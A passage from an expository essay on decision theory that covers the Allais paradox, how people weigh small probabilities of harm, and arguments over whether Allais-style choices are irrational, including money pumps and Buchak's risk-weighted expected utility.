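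Other experimenters have had people make the same choices again without showing them any argument or axiom. Herweg and colleagues review this work and report that people's choices tend to be more consistent with expected utility the second time. That fits the German experiment, in which many reverse violations disappeared, and it suggests that some violations are mistakes that people correct when they have more time. It is harder to explain in this way why some people adopted the Allais pattern after reading an argument for it, because their first choices were already consistent with expected utility.

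## How people respond to small probabilities of serious harm

In Allais's first choice, the risk is a 1% chance of missing a fortune. Many of the risks that households and governments face involve harm, and their probabilities may be hundreds or millions of times smaller. People will pay a lot to eliminate some tiny risks and do nothing about larger ones. The size of the probability explains little of this inconsistency. It matters more whether the risk has caught people's attention, whether they can eliminate it completely, and whether they learned about it from a stated figure or from experience.

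### Paying to reach zero

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky credit the economist Richard Zeckhauser with a question about Russian roulette. Suppose someone forces you to play with a six-chamber gun, but first lets you pay to have one bullet removed. Would you pay as much to go from four bullets to three as from one to none? Either purchase lowers your chance of dying by about 17 percentage points. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that most people feel they would pay much more to remove the only bullet. This is a thought experiment, and they gave no sample or figures.

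Expected utility theory favours the opposite answer. If death has a utility of 0 and money is no use to the dead, you should pay to remove the only bullet until life with your remaining money is worth five-sixths of life with all of it. With four bullets, removing one raises your chance of survival from two-sixths to three-sixths, so you should pay until life is worth only two-thirds as much. You should pay more in this case because you are less likely to survive to use the money. If Tversky and Kahneman's median weights for losses apply to the chance of death, the fractions become 77% for the only bullet and 80% for one of four. Removing the only bullet is then worth slightly more, but not "much more".

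People show the same dislike of a small leftover risk when they buy insurance. In surveys that Wakker, Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler published in 1997, people wanted a discount of more than 20% on a policy with a 1% chance of not paying out. Under expected utility, the discount should be close to 1%.

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, studied much smaller risks. Interviewers showed about 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, a realistic but fictitious bottle of insecticide or toilet cleaner. They said that it caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 for every 10,000 bottles. The shoppers then said how much more they would pay for safer versions. The differences between their average answers give a value for each successive cut of 5 per 10,000 in both risks:

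| Product and injuries | From 15 to 10 | From 10 to 5 | From 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide: inhalation and skin poisoning | $1.04 | $0.34 | $2.41 |
| Insecticide: inhalation and child poisoning | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 |
| Toilet cleaner: gassing and eye burns | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 |
| Toilet cleaner: gassing and child poisoning | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 |

The last cut, which removed the risks entirely, was worth four to eleven times as much as the middle one. In every group, at least 59% of people valued the last cut more, and no more than 11% valued it less.

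Viscusi and colleagues point out that economic theory predicts some drop in value between the first cut and the second, because people who have already paid for safety have less money left. But having a dollar less can't make the next cut worth two-thirds less. It seems more likely that people barely distinguished a reduction of 5 from a reduction of 10, which would make the middle cut seem worth too little and the last one too much.

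Other answers in the same survey avoid this problem. People in the first group offered $2.05 to eliminate inhalation poisoning alone and $1.85 to eliminate skin poisoning alone, but only $1.37 to prevent ten injuries of each kind. They offered more to prevent 15 injuries than to prevent 20. Someone who thought inhalation poisoning was more than twice as bad as skin poisoning might offer more to eliminate it, but could not then consistently do the same for skin poisoning. The averages show the same contradiction in three of the four groups. People offered this premium for eliminating just one named risk, even though the other remained and the bottle was still dangerous.

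The shoppers reacted even more strongly to added risk. When the interviewers proposed raising both rates from 15 to 16 per 10,000, between 62% and 77% of people in each group said they would not buy the product at any discount. Those who named a price wanted at least six times as much per unit of risk as they had offered for a reduction. Some shoppers may have distrusted a manufacturer that would make its product more dangerous. But the refusals can't reflect a fixed value of safety, because the same people had just offered modest amounts for larger reductions.

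### Outcomes that arouse strong feelings

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that people pay less attention to probability when an outcome arouses strong emotions. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
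|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Raising the probability from 1% to 99% multiplied the price students would pay to avoid losing money by 18, but multiplied the price they would pay to avoid a shock by only 1.4. The shock result is an extreme case of insensitivity to probability. Students offered surprisingly little to avoid a shock that was almost certain, so overreaction doesn't fully describe their behavior.

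Pleasant outcomes had a similar effect. When both were certain, 70% of students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star, but when each had a 1% chance, 65% preferred the kiss.

A common explanation is that people judge a risk by how they feel when they picture the outcome, and the picture is much the same whether the chance is 1% or 10%. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov offered a simpler account in *Valuing Money and Things* (2010). People can multiply a $20 loss by its probability, but an electric shock has no number to multiply. Most serious harms are both upsetting and hard to put a dollar value on, so both accounts predict that people will be insensitive to their probability.

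People may react strongly to a frightening risk because they think its outcome is worse than others, not because they have misjudged its probability. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, cite a finding by Viscusi that people valued preventing deaths from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing deaths from natural disasters. Someone can hold that view and still judge the odds of each sensibly.

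The same caution applies to *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* (Gill, 2021). In two studies, with 1,006 American adults and 672 students, participants rated the dilemma of whether a car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian, when it can't avoid harming one of them, as more important than any technical, legal or other ethical challenge facing self-driving cars. Critics say such dilemmas will hardly ever occur, but people may want an answer because of the principle involved, however often they expect the situation to arise.

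### Insurance and the risks people ignore

Many people choose not to insure against small risks. In 1993 Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey published experiments in which participants bid for insurance against losses of real money. When a loss was fairly likely, most bids were close to the expected loss, which is the amount at stake multiplied by the probability of losing it. When the probability was only 1%, the bids formed two clusters, one at zero and the other far above the expected loss.

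An average bid hides the split between people who ignore a small risk and people who greatly overweight it. If half of a group bids zero and the other half bids four times the expected loss, the average bid is twice the expected loss. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that people moderately overweight small risks, although nobody in the group does.

In a 2009 experiment, Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout found that participants bought more insurance against rarer, larger losses than against likelier, smaller ones. The researchers made the loss larger whenever they made it less likely, so that the expected loss stayed the same, and they kept the insurer's mark-up constant. They concluded that something other than low probability must explain why people often fail to insure against disasters.

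Many homeowners at risk of flooding don't insure against it. In American flood-risk maps, a high-risk zone has at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. Katherine Wagner, an economist, found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in these zones bought flood insurance, although premiums were only about two-thirds of their own expected costs. At that price, even someone with no aversion to risk should buy it. Low uptake alone doesn't prove that homeowners ignored the risk, because some may have been short of cash, distrusted insurers or expected the government to help them after a flood.

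The timing of purchases is better evidence that attention matters. Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities jumped in the year after a flood, then gradually fell back to its old level. Communities that had escaped the flood but shared a television market with flooded ones also bought more insurance, though the increase was only about a third as large. The pattern best fits the explanation that people learn from recent floods but forget older ones or never hear about them.

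Organisations also neglect rare disasters, sometimes deliberately. McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026), in *High impact low probability events*, reviewed 109 papers and concluded that such events often fall below the threshold at which governments and companies act. An organisation with a limited budget may acknowledge a rare disaster but spend its money on something less extreme that it considers more likely. That can be reasonable, but it is a mistake if the organisation drops the rare event from its plans without comparing the costs.

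### Learning about a risk from experience

In most experiments on the Allais paradox, researchers tell people the probabilities, but outside the laboratory people usually have to judge a risk from their own experience. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared the two situations with 100 students. Half read a description of each pair of lotteries. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could sample outcomes by pressing each one as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

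| Choice | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of 4, over 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| A 20% chance of 4, over a 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| A certain loss of 3, over a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |

The first two rows are Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem with smaller prizes. As usual, more of the students who read the odds took the riskier option when both options were uncertain. The pattern reversed among students who sampled. They had little fear of the 20% chance of getting nothing, so the certain prize lost most of its appeal. The last row is more relevant to judgments of harm. Most students who read about a 10% chance of a big loss paid to avoid it, while most who sampled took the risk.

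Many of the students had probably never seen the big loss, because they typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per button. Someone who draws seven times from a lottery with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of seeing no loss. Rarer events are even easier to miss. If a hazard strikes once in 1,000 occasions, about 90% of people who have faced it 100 times will never have been harmed.

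Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 participants and confirmed that people choose differently from description than from experience. The largest cause was that people drew small samples. Some of the difference remained even when people had seen each outcome about as often as its probability implied, so they may also weigh probabilities differently after sampling. The difference varied by problem and was larger when one option was safe.

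These results explain how the same hazard can alarm a person who reads a risk assessment and leave a neighbour unmoved after 20 uneventful years. The neighbour may reason well about probability, but their experience contains almost no information about an event that rare. If the event has never happened, everyone's experience is equally reassuring.

### Ignored or overweighted

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them, and that the weighting function is therefore not well behaved near 0 and 1. A plausible reading is that people first decide, perhaps without noticing, whether a chance is worth considering, and then crudely weigh the chances they do consider.

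The time span over which a risk is stated can affect how people respond to it. In a 1978 study, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people the chance of dying on a single car journey, about 1 in 3.5 million, and told others the chance over a lifetime of driving, about 1%. More of those who saw the lifetime figure said they expected to wear their seat belts more often. Similarly, a 1% chance of flooding each year amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage.

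Once people consider a small risk, they have little sense of how small it is. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Kahneman asked people in 2001 about the safety of a chemical plant. When each person saw only one figure for the annual risk of death, the answers were much the same whether it was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. People needed detailed comparisons with more familiar risks, such as car accidents, before their answers reflected the difference.

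There may be a similar cut-off for gains. *People neglect small probability events*, a forum post, describes an experiment on the St Petersburg gamble, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every extra toss. Each additional toss allowed adds half a euro to the average payout, because the prize is twice as large and half as likely. Yet participants gave the same range of valuations to every version with chances below 1 in 16 and prizes above €16. The post quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that people were ignoring all chances of that size. He suspected that they limit how many possibilities they consider at once, which would make this another effect of complexity.

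### A poisoned pill and forty years in a room

Few experimenters have asked about outcomes that most people would call catastrophic. The economists Olivier Chanel and Graciela Chichilnisky did so twice. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) uses answers to a question emailed to members of a French research centre in quantitative economics. The members had to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly, and say whether they would swallow one at random for €152,450 (a million francs).

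| | Asked | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 64 | 33 (52%) | 31 (48%) |
| 2009 | 120 | 77 (64%) | 43 (36%) |

On a standard expected utility calculation, anyone who refuses must value their own life at more than €150 trillion. Economists usually estimate, from the risks people accept for money, that people value their lives at a few million dollars. At $5.5 million per life, avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of death is worth about half a cent. That chance is roughly the risk of dying in a car journey of a few hundred metres. Ignorance doesn't easily explain the refusals, since 84% of the 1998 group had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics.

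The second survey included 57 people from the first, of whom 42 gave the same answer after 11 years. Twelve switched from accepting to refusing and three switched the other way. Nine of these 15 had children between the surveys, and one explained that even a tiny extra risk might have painful consequences for them. Another person switched to accepting after noticing that they took much bigger risks in everyday life for far less money.

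Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that people who refused focused on the frightening outcome and disregarded its probability. That is a reasonable guess, but their question can't confirm it, because everyone faced the same probability and payment. If about half of a similar group also refused at 1 in 100,000, that would be good evidence that the probability hardly mattered. People might also refuse because they object to gambling with their lives for money, or because they don't believe anyone could guarantee exactly one bad pill in a billion. Three people said the payment was too small, so at least some of those who refused were weighing the money against the risk.

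In the more elaborate 2009 experiment, Chanel and Chichilnisky asked 50 graduate students to imagine that kidnappers were holding them alone in a room with nothing to do. The students first compared lotteries over different lengths of detention, which measured how bad each student considered the extra months. They then stated the probabilities that made various lotteries as bad as a guaranteed period in the room. Finally, they opened an envelope and found that the worst outcome was now 40 years. Eight students had given inconsistent answers in the earlier parts, which left 42 for the analysis.

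For a student who thinks every month is equally bad, the final question would be a choice between nine months for certain and a lottery that usually gives three months but has a small probability of giving 40 years. The lottery's good outcome is six months shorter than the certain option, and its bad outcome is 477 months longer than its good one, so the two options are equally bad when the probability of 40 years is 6/477, or about 1.3%. Chanel and Chichilnisky made a prediction of this kind for every student and counted an answer as consistent if it was within a factor of five of the prediction.

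| Probability of 40 years that the student gave | Students |
|---|---|
| Zero | 10 |
| Above zero, but less than a fifth of the prediction | 9 |
| Within a factor of five | 17 |
| More than five times the prediction | 6 |

By this count, 25 of the 42 students (60%) departed from their earlier behaviour. The paper's headline figure is 52%, because its conclusion treats three of the six high answers as consistent. Nineteen students were more cautious than predicted, while three, who were probably confused, were apparently willing to accept a 40% or 50% chance of 40 years to save a few months. One student wrote of being completely terrified and choosing first 100% and then 0%.

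The evidence that fear affected the other 19 is weaker than it looks. The predictions assume that each month of a 40-year detention is as bad as a month of a short one, but the students had only compared periods of months. Forty years would take away most of a student's adult life, including any chance of a career or children. If that made it 13 times as bad as the monthly scale implies, the student in the example should accept a chance of only 1 in 1,000, even without distorting the probability. The nine low answers above zero ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, so the severity of the outcome could explain at least some of them.

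An answer of zero is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means that nine months in the room is no worse than three, which nobody believes. These ten students probably meant that no chance of 40 years was acceptable, or that the acceptable chance was too small to write down. A form that accepts only a single number can't distinguish a refusal from a very small probability. Chanel and Chichilnisky prefer a theory of Chichilnisky's that adds a term for extreme events to expected utility. It fits all 42 students' answers, but the weight on that term can vary from person to person, so it would have fitted almost any other answers too.

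### Weights for chances below 1%

Researchers sometimes need a weight for a probability far smaller than any in the experiments used to fit the weighting function. In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) offered about 300 people in the UK gambles between better and worse lives. Some gambles included a risk of death, and the chance of the worse outcome went down to one in a million. To check whether overweighting might have distorted their results, they used a curve that Richard Gonzalez and George Wu had fitted in 1999 to ten people's choices involving probabilities of at least 1%. At one in a million, the curve gives a weight of about 0.002, some 2,000 times the actual probability.

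That figure depends heavily on which curve one extends. Here are the results for four curves from the literature, each with its published parameters:

| Curve | Weight at 1% | Weight at one in a million | Overweighting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, losses | 0.040 | 0.00007 | 70-fold |
| Tversky and Kahneman, gains | 0.055 | 0.0002 | 220-fold |
| Gonzalez and Wu | 0.093 | 0.0018 | 1,800-fold |
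| Prelec (1998) | 0.067 | 0.0040 | 4,000-fold |

The largest weight these formulas give is about 2.3 times the smallest at a probability of 1%, and 56 times at one in a million. Researchers can't distinguish the formulas using data from ordinary probabilities, so the weight they calculate for a very small probability depends on which formula they choose. The weights also vary between people. Cooper and colleagues got a 30,000-fold overweighting when they used the parameters of Gonzalez and Wu's most extreme participant.

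They acknowledged that they were extrapolating and said that nobody had measured weights for probabilities below 1%. That may well be right for one in a million, but it is too strong for everything under 1%. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between losing 5 for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, and 83% chose the certain loss. Under Tversky and Kahneman's later estimate of how people value losses, that choice requires a weight of at least 0.0023, more than twice the probability, but it doesn't determine the exact weight.

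Betting markets provide estimates of how people weigh small probabilities when real money is at stake. In 2010, Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers analysed millions of starts in American horse races. Bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost an average of 61% of the money staked, compared with 23% for bets on horses picked at random. They found that misjudgement of small probabilities explained the betting better than a love of risk did. These are good data for chances below 1%, but the stakes are small and the outcomes are mostly pleasant to imagine.

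The household product survey also gives evidence about the shape of the curve for harms. If what people will pay to remove a risk is proportional to its weight, the amounts that Viscusi and colleagues report imply that a risk of 5 in 10,000 had between 45% and 71% of the weight of a risk of 15 in 10,000, though it was only a third as likely. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses predicts 47%, and Gonzalez and Wu's predicts 63%. But these curves also predict that a cut from 10 to 5 in 10,000 would be worth more than a cut from 15 to 10, and in all four groups it was worth less.

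In a 2001 survey, Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham asked people what they would pay for a car safety device that reduced an annual risk of death of a few in 10,000. Without a visual aid, people offered about the same amount for a larger reduction as for a smaller one. When the researchers showed the risk as a few marked dots among 25,000, the offers rose almost in proportion to the reduction. Because the dots changed the answers so much, people may have no fixed weight for such small chances that a better experiment could uncover.

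The gambles that Cooper and colleagues offered don't show whether people overweight very small chances of harm. Most of the decisions they used to compare models involved chances of 1% or more, and adding a probability weighting function did not improve the overall fit. Participants accepted the very unlikely risks slightly less often than the models predicted. They may have overweighted the chance, or they may have thought the outcome was worse than the models assumed. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to test the same harm at several very small probabilities and show that people noticed the difference.

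## Whether the Allais choices are irrational

Gamble A is a certain 100 million francs, and B is a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. C is an 11% chance of 100 million, and D is a 10% chance of 500 million. Someone who misreads the odds, or doesn't bother to work them out, has made a mistake. Decision theorists still disagree about whether it is also a mistake to understand the gambles, choose A and then D, and stand by both choices. Savage came to think it was, while Allais thought it could be perfectly reasonable.

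### Savage and the shared tickets

Savage's argument uses his 100 numbered tickets. In each problem, your choice makes no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, and the two problems are identical on tickets 1 to 11. Samuelson argued similarly that because a coin can't land both heads and tails, what you would get on tails is no reason to change your mind about what you want on heads.

Someone can find this persuasive without accepting a formula. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how Savage reasoned his way from D to C. He would rather have C if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, and he doesn't mind which he has if any other ticket does, so he would rather have C than D. They find nothing wrong with this as reasoning, but they ask why the preference for D was the mistaken one. Savage preferred D when he looked at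 the probabilities, and when he looked at the tickets he preferred a sure 100 million to a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. Both preferences were gut reactions, and his conclusion is no more secure than the one he started from. He could also have become consistent by keeping D and changing A to B.

Savage defended the word "error" with the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trivial beside the price of the car. But the man realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. As Dietrich and colleagues point out, the two situations draw his attention to different comparisons, much as 89% against 90% feels different from zero against 1%, and Savage never explains what makes one comparison the right one. The example is still convincing, because $93.85 would buy the same things in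 either case. But Allais disputed that adding one percentage point to the risk of getting nothing matters equally in both choices.

Allais later took up Hagen's point that the two choices stop matching if different tickets win in D. This defends the Allais choices only for people who care which tickets win, perhaps because they would check afterwards what the other option would have paid. Anyone who thinks D is equally good whichever ten tickets win must rank the two versions of D equally, so an argument for preferring C to one version is also an argument for preferring C to the other.

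Kahneman and Tversky sided with Savage, although their theory did more than any other to explain why people choose A and D. They wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", which people would normally correct if they noticed them. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has turned that idea into a definition, calling behaviour rational for a person who does not wish to change it after seeing it analysed. By this standard, the same choices were irrational for Savage, who revised them, and rational for Allais, who did not. No argument about tickets can therefore settle the matter for everyone, since people who hear the arguments change their choices in both directions.

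### Allais and the gamble as a whole

Allais objected to judging tickets 1 to 11 on their own because he thought the chances making up a gamble could complement one another. Economists call two goods complements when having one makes the other more valuable, like a left shoe and a right shoe. In option A, 11 chances of winning 100 million combine with 89 more chances of the same prize to make it certain, whereas in option C the same 11 chances are combined with 89 chances of nothing. The importance of a 1% chance of nothing also depends on the rest of the gamble. Removing it from option B would guarantee the person a fortune, but option D has a 90% chance of nothing, so removing one percentage point would still leave the person very likely to get nothing. A cautious person might give up a lot to avoid that extra 1% in the first choice and hardly anything in the second.

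Shoes complement each other because people wear both at once, but nobody receives both the heads prize and the tails prize in Samuelson's coin example, which suggests that the prizes are not complements. Allais replied that people choose before the draw, when they face the whole spread of chances, and not after it, when only one outcome is left. He thought that reasoning backwards from the result left out how the chances combine, which he considered essential.

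Neither man could win this exchange without assuming what he wanted to prove. The independence axiom looks obvious to someone who thinks outcomes matter only one at a time, but arbitrary to someone who thinks the shape of the whole gamble can matter. Mongin concludes that Allais found real reasons for choosing A and D, but that rationality does not require anyone to act on them. He compares a concern for certainty to a flattening utility curve, which economists regard as neither rational nor irrational. Allais was sometimes tempted to claim more, and wrote that for a very prudent person some implications of the axiom could be "entirely irrational". Mongin argues that showing this would require the prudent person to hold a general rule of conduct that permits A and D and forbids the pairs consistent with the axiom. The weaker claim, that A and D are permissible, is enough to answer Samuelson,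 who had told the Paris conference that the axioms followed from the idea of rationality under risk.

### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

Defenders of expected utility have tried to settle this dispute with money-pump arguments, which look at choices made in sequence. If a series of choices that each seem sensible can lead people with the Allais pattern to pay for something they could have had for free, that would count against the pattern, whatever one thinks about tickets.

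In Kahneman and Tversky's pair of choices, many people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Imagine a game that begins with a draw. Three times out of four, the game ends there and pays nothing. Otherwise, you get either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, depending on a switch that is initially set to the certain 3,000.

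- Before the draw, leaving the switch alone gives you a 25% chance of 3,000, and flipping it gives you a 20% chance of 4,000. You prefer the second, so you pay 1 to flip it.
- The draw goes your way and the game continues. Now the switch offers 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. You prefer the certain sum, so you pay another 1 to flip it back.

The switch is back where it started and you are 2 poorer. If the game had ended at the draw, you would have lost 1 for nothing. You would have done better in every case by leaving the switch alone.

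A person who thinks ahead can avoid this. If you know that you will flip the switch back later, you have no reason to pay to flip it now. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that an argument is unconvincing if it works only on people who don't think ahead, and he describes another that works on people who do. Suppose the switch starts at the 80% chance of 4,000, and you will be able to move it to the certain 3,000 if the game continues. You prefer the present setting but know that you will change it after the draw, so you pay 1 now to lock the switch, even though you could have kept the same gamble for free by not moving it.

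Allais's own gambles need a more elaborate trap, because someone who prefers A to B doesn't have to prefer 100 million to a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million when those are the only two options. The simple switch may therefore not work. Gustafsson solves this problem with a coin toss. You start with an arrangement that gives you option C if the coin lands heads and option B if it lands tails. After the toss, you may pay a fee, such as 20,000 francs, to swap C for D or B for A. If your preferences follow the Allais pattern, you will pay whichever way the coin lands, provided the fee is small enough.

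| | Heads | Tails | Overall chance of 500 million | Of 100 million | Of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swaps | C | B | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| After the swaps | D | A | 5% | 50% | 45% |

Before the toss, you can see that the swaps' only effect will be a certain loss of 20,000 francs. So if someone offers to cancel them in advance for 10,000, you should accept. You then have your original arrangement minus 10,000 francs, when you could have kept that arrangement for free by turning down every offer.

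The sum is trivial and nobody is likely to make these offers, but a defender of the Allais choices should worry that you are paying for protection against your own later decisions, with no new information and no change of taste. Gustafsson lists the assumptions the argument needs. The important one is that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. Without it, you could plan to refuse the swaps and then stick to the plan.

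The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a policy of this kind, called resolute choice, in which people stick to a plan even when they would choose differently without it. Gustafsson thinks the policy stops being plausible once its supporters describe it in detail. If you still want the swap when the time comes, refusing it means acting against your preference. If having made a plan changes what you want, its supporters have to explain why it should.

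### Risks that are over

The economist Mark Machina offered such an explanation in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). He argued that a risk you have already borne, or "consumed", can still affect what you should choose next. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would be equally happy to give it to either child, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it over. The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin argues that his mother still prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. She can reasonably refuse, because he has had his chance.

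A person who follows Machina in the switch game still counts the opening draw after surviving it. They treat the certain 3,000 as part of what was a 25% chance and the gamble as part of what was a 20% chance. They preferred the 20% chance, so they leave the switch at the gamble instead of paying to move it back. In the coin game, they refuse both swaps because they remember that the swaps would leave the overall odds unchanged. Etchart (2002) likewise argues that a person can depart from expected utility and still carry out their plans.

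The economist Peter Hammond had defended the opposite principle, known in this debate as consequentialism, which holds that people should consider only where a decision can lead and ignore how they reached it. Suppose two people can each choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. One has just survived a 75% risk of getting nothing, while the other was offered the choice outright. They have the same tastes and the same possible futures, yet by Machina's reasoning the first should gamble and the second should take the certain 3,000. The mother has a good answer to Benjamin because the first toss treated him fairly, but it is harder to see why a past draw should affect the choice of someone gambling alone.

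Someone who counts past risks must also decide how far back to go. A person facing Allais's first choice has already survived childhood illnesses, road accidents and other risks. Seen from far enough back, even option A was only a chance of 100 million, so it loses the certainty that made it special. Machina's principle therefore justifies the Allais pattern only if there is a reason to include the opening draw and leave out everything before it. The start of the plan is a natural place to begin, but it is also convenient for anyone defending the pattern.

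Still, disregarding past risks altogether has a drawback. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, observe that similar arguments from sequences of choices apply to people who prefer fair lotteries, and few would call the mother irrational. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) rejects the money-pump argument on more general grounds. It argues that people value the spread of chances either for its own sake or only for where it leads. If they value it for its own sake, someone who pays to keep a spread they like gets something for the money. If they don't, they have no reason to make a bad series of trades because of that attitude, and can avoid the trades without changing their preferences.

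This weakens the charge of irrationality, but a person who cares about the spread of chances still has to choose between paying the fee, acting against a present preference, and letting old risks influence new decisions. Expected utility maximisers never face that choice, which is an advantage of their theory, but a person who cares a great deal about certainty could reasonably decide to give up that advantage.

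### Buchak's risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak based a theory of rational choice on the idea that people may care about how outcomes are spread. She defended it in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), and *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) explains it with a choice between two jobs. A stable job has a certain utility of 4. A job at a start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1 (if the start-up fails), a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7.

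The expected utility of the start-up is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job. One can reach the same figure by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. In Buchak's theory, a risk function r(p) replaces that chance with a weight, which says how much the person cares about benefits they will get only with probability p. With r(p) = p², the start-up looks like this:

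| Improvement | Chance of getting it | Weight | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 1 unit of utility | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| The next 3 units | 80% | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| The next 2 units | 30% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The last 1 unit | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The total is 3.10, so this person takes the stable job. Someone with r(p) equal to the square root of p, who cares more about the better outcomes, values the start-up at 4.88 and joins it. Buchak calls this calculation risk-weighted expected utility, and it equals ordinary expected utility when r(p) = p. It has the same form as the rank-dependent formula from the theories of actual behaviour, but she presents it as a standard that a rational person may follow.

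With r(p) = p² and u(0) = 0, Allais's options are worth:

| Option | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|
| A | u(100) |
| B | 0.9801 × u(100) + 0.01 × [u(500) − u(100)] |
| C | 0.0121 × u(100) |
| D | 0.01 × u(500) |

A beats B when 0.0199 × u(100) is more than 0.01 × [u(500) − u(100)], or when u(500)/u(100) is below 2.99. D beats C when the ratio is above 1.21. Anyone whose ratio is between 1.21 and 2.99 should therefore choose A and D. That includes someone whose utility is the square root of the winnings (a ratio of 2.24) and someone with logarithmic utility who already owns 10 million francs (a ratio of 1.64). Under expected utility, both would have to choose B and D.

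Buchak's defence starts from what it takes to choose good means to your ends. Utilities measure how much you want each outcome, and probabilities measure how likely an action is to produce it. She argues that these are not enough to pick an action when one option has a better worst case and another has a better best case, because you also have to decide how much a guaranteed minimum matters compared with a chance of something wonderful. Expected utility theory requires everyone to weigh each benefit exactly in proportion to its probability, and she sees no reason why rationality should require this. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that she doesn't object to people maximising expected utility, only to the claim that everyone must.

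Buchak's theory still limits which preferences count as rational. She proves that people whose preferences satisfy a set of axioms weaker than those behind expected utility behave as though they had one utility function, one set of probabilities and one risk function. They never choose a dominated option, whereas the original version of prospect theory allowed such choices.

That concession helps Gustafsson. He needs only a weak version of a principle Buchak accepts to show that the coin-toss arrangement is better with a small fee than with a larger one, so she can't escape his money pump by rejecting that step and has to reject another. In her book she argues that no argument of this kind shows that only expected utility maximisers are rational, but her followers still need an account of what to do when they are offered the swaps. They have the same options, with the same drawbacks, as anyone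 else with the Allais pattern.

Another objection is that the calculation above leaves out the other uncertainties in a person's life. Buchak intends outcomes in the theory to include everything the person cares about, but the calculation treats "nothing" as a single fixed outcome, even though the life of someone who wins nothing may go well or badly. Suppose a fair coin, unconnected with the gamble, decides whether the person's life goes well or badly. Suppose also that this difference matters more to the person than winning 500 million francs, and that the utility of the winnings is added to the utility of the rest of the person's life. With r(p) = p², the Allais pattern now appears only if u(500)/u(100) is between about 1.11 and 1.27. The people with square-root and logarithmic utility go back to choosing B and D.

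The range shrinks because no option is certain any more. Even A leaves the person with a 50% chance of a bad life, and the extra 1% risk in B no longer falls entirely on the worst outcome they could face. Under expected utility, the coin would make no difference. A defender can say that people are entitled to consider a gamble by itself. That may be so, but then what they should choose depends on which other uncertainties they count as part of it, and the theory doesn't specify which ones to count. This is the most serious difficulty for Buchak's treatment of the Allais paradox, because a real person facing the first choice would have many such uncertainties.

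### Whether a missed fortune is part of the outcome

One can accept both the independence axiom and the choice of A and D by describing the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed 100 million francs may be a different outcome from winning nothing after a long shot, because the first gives the person something to regret. If the two outcomes differ, B and D no longer contain the same "nothing", and choosing A and D doesn't contradict the axiom. The philosopher John Broome is the best-known defender of describing outcomes this finely.

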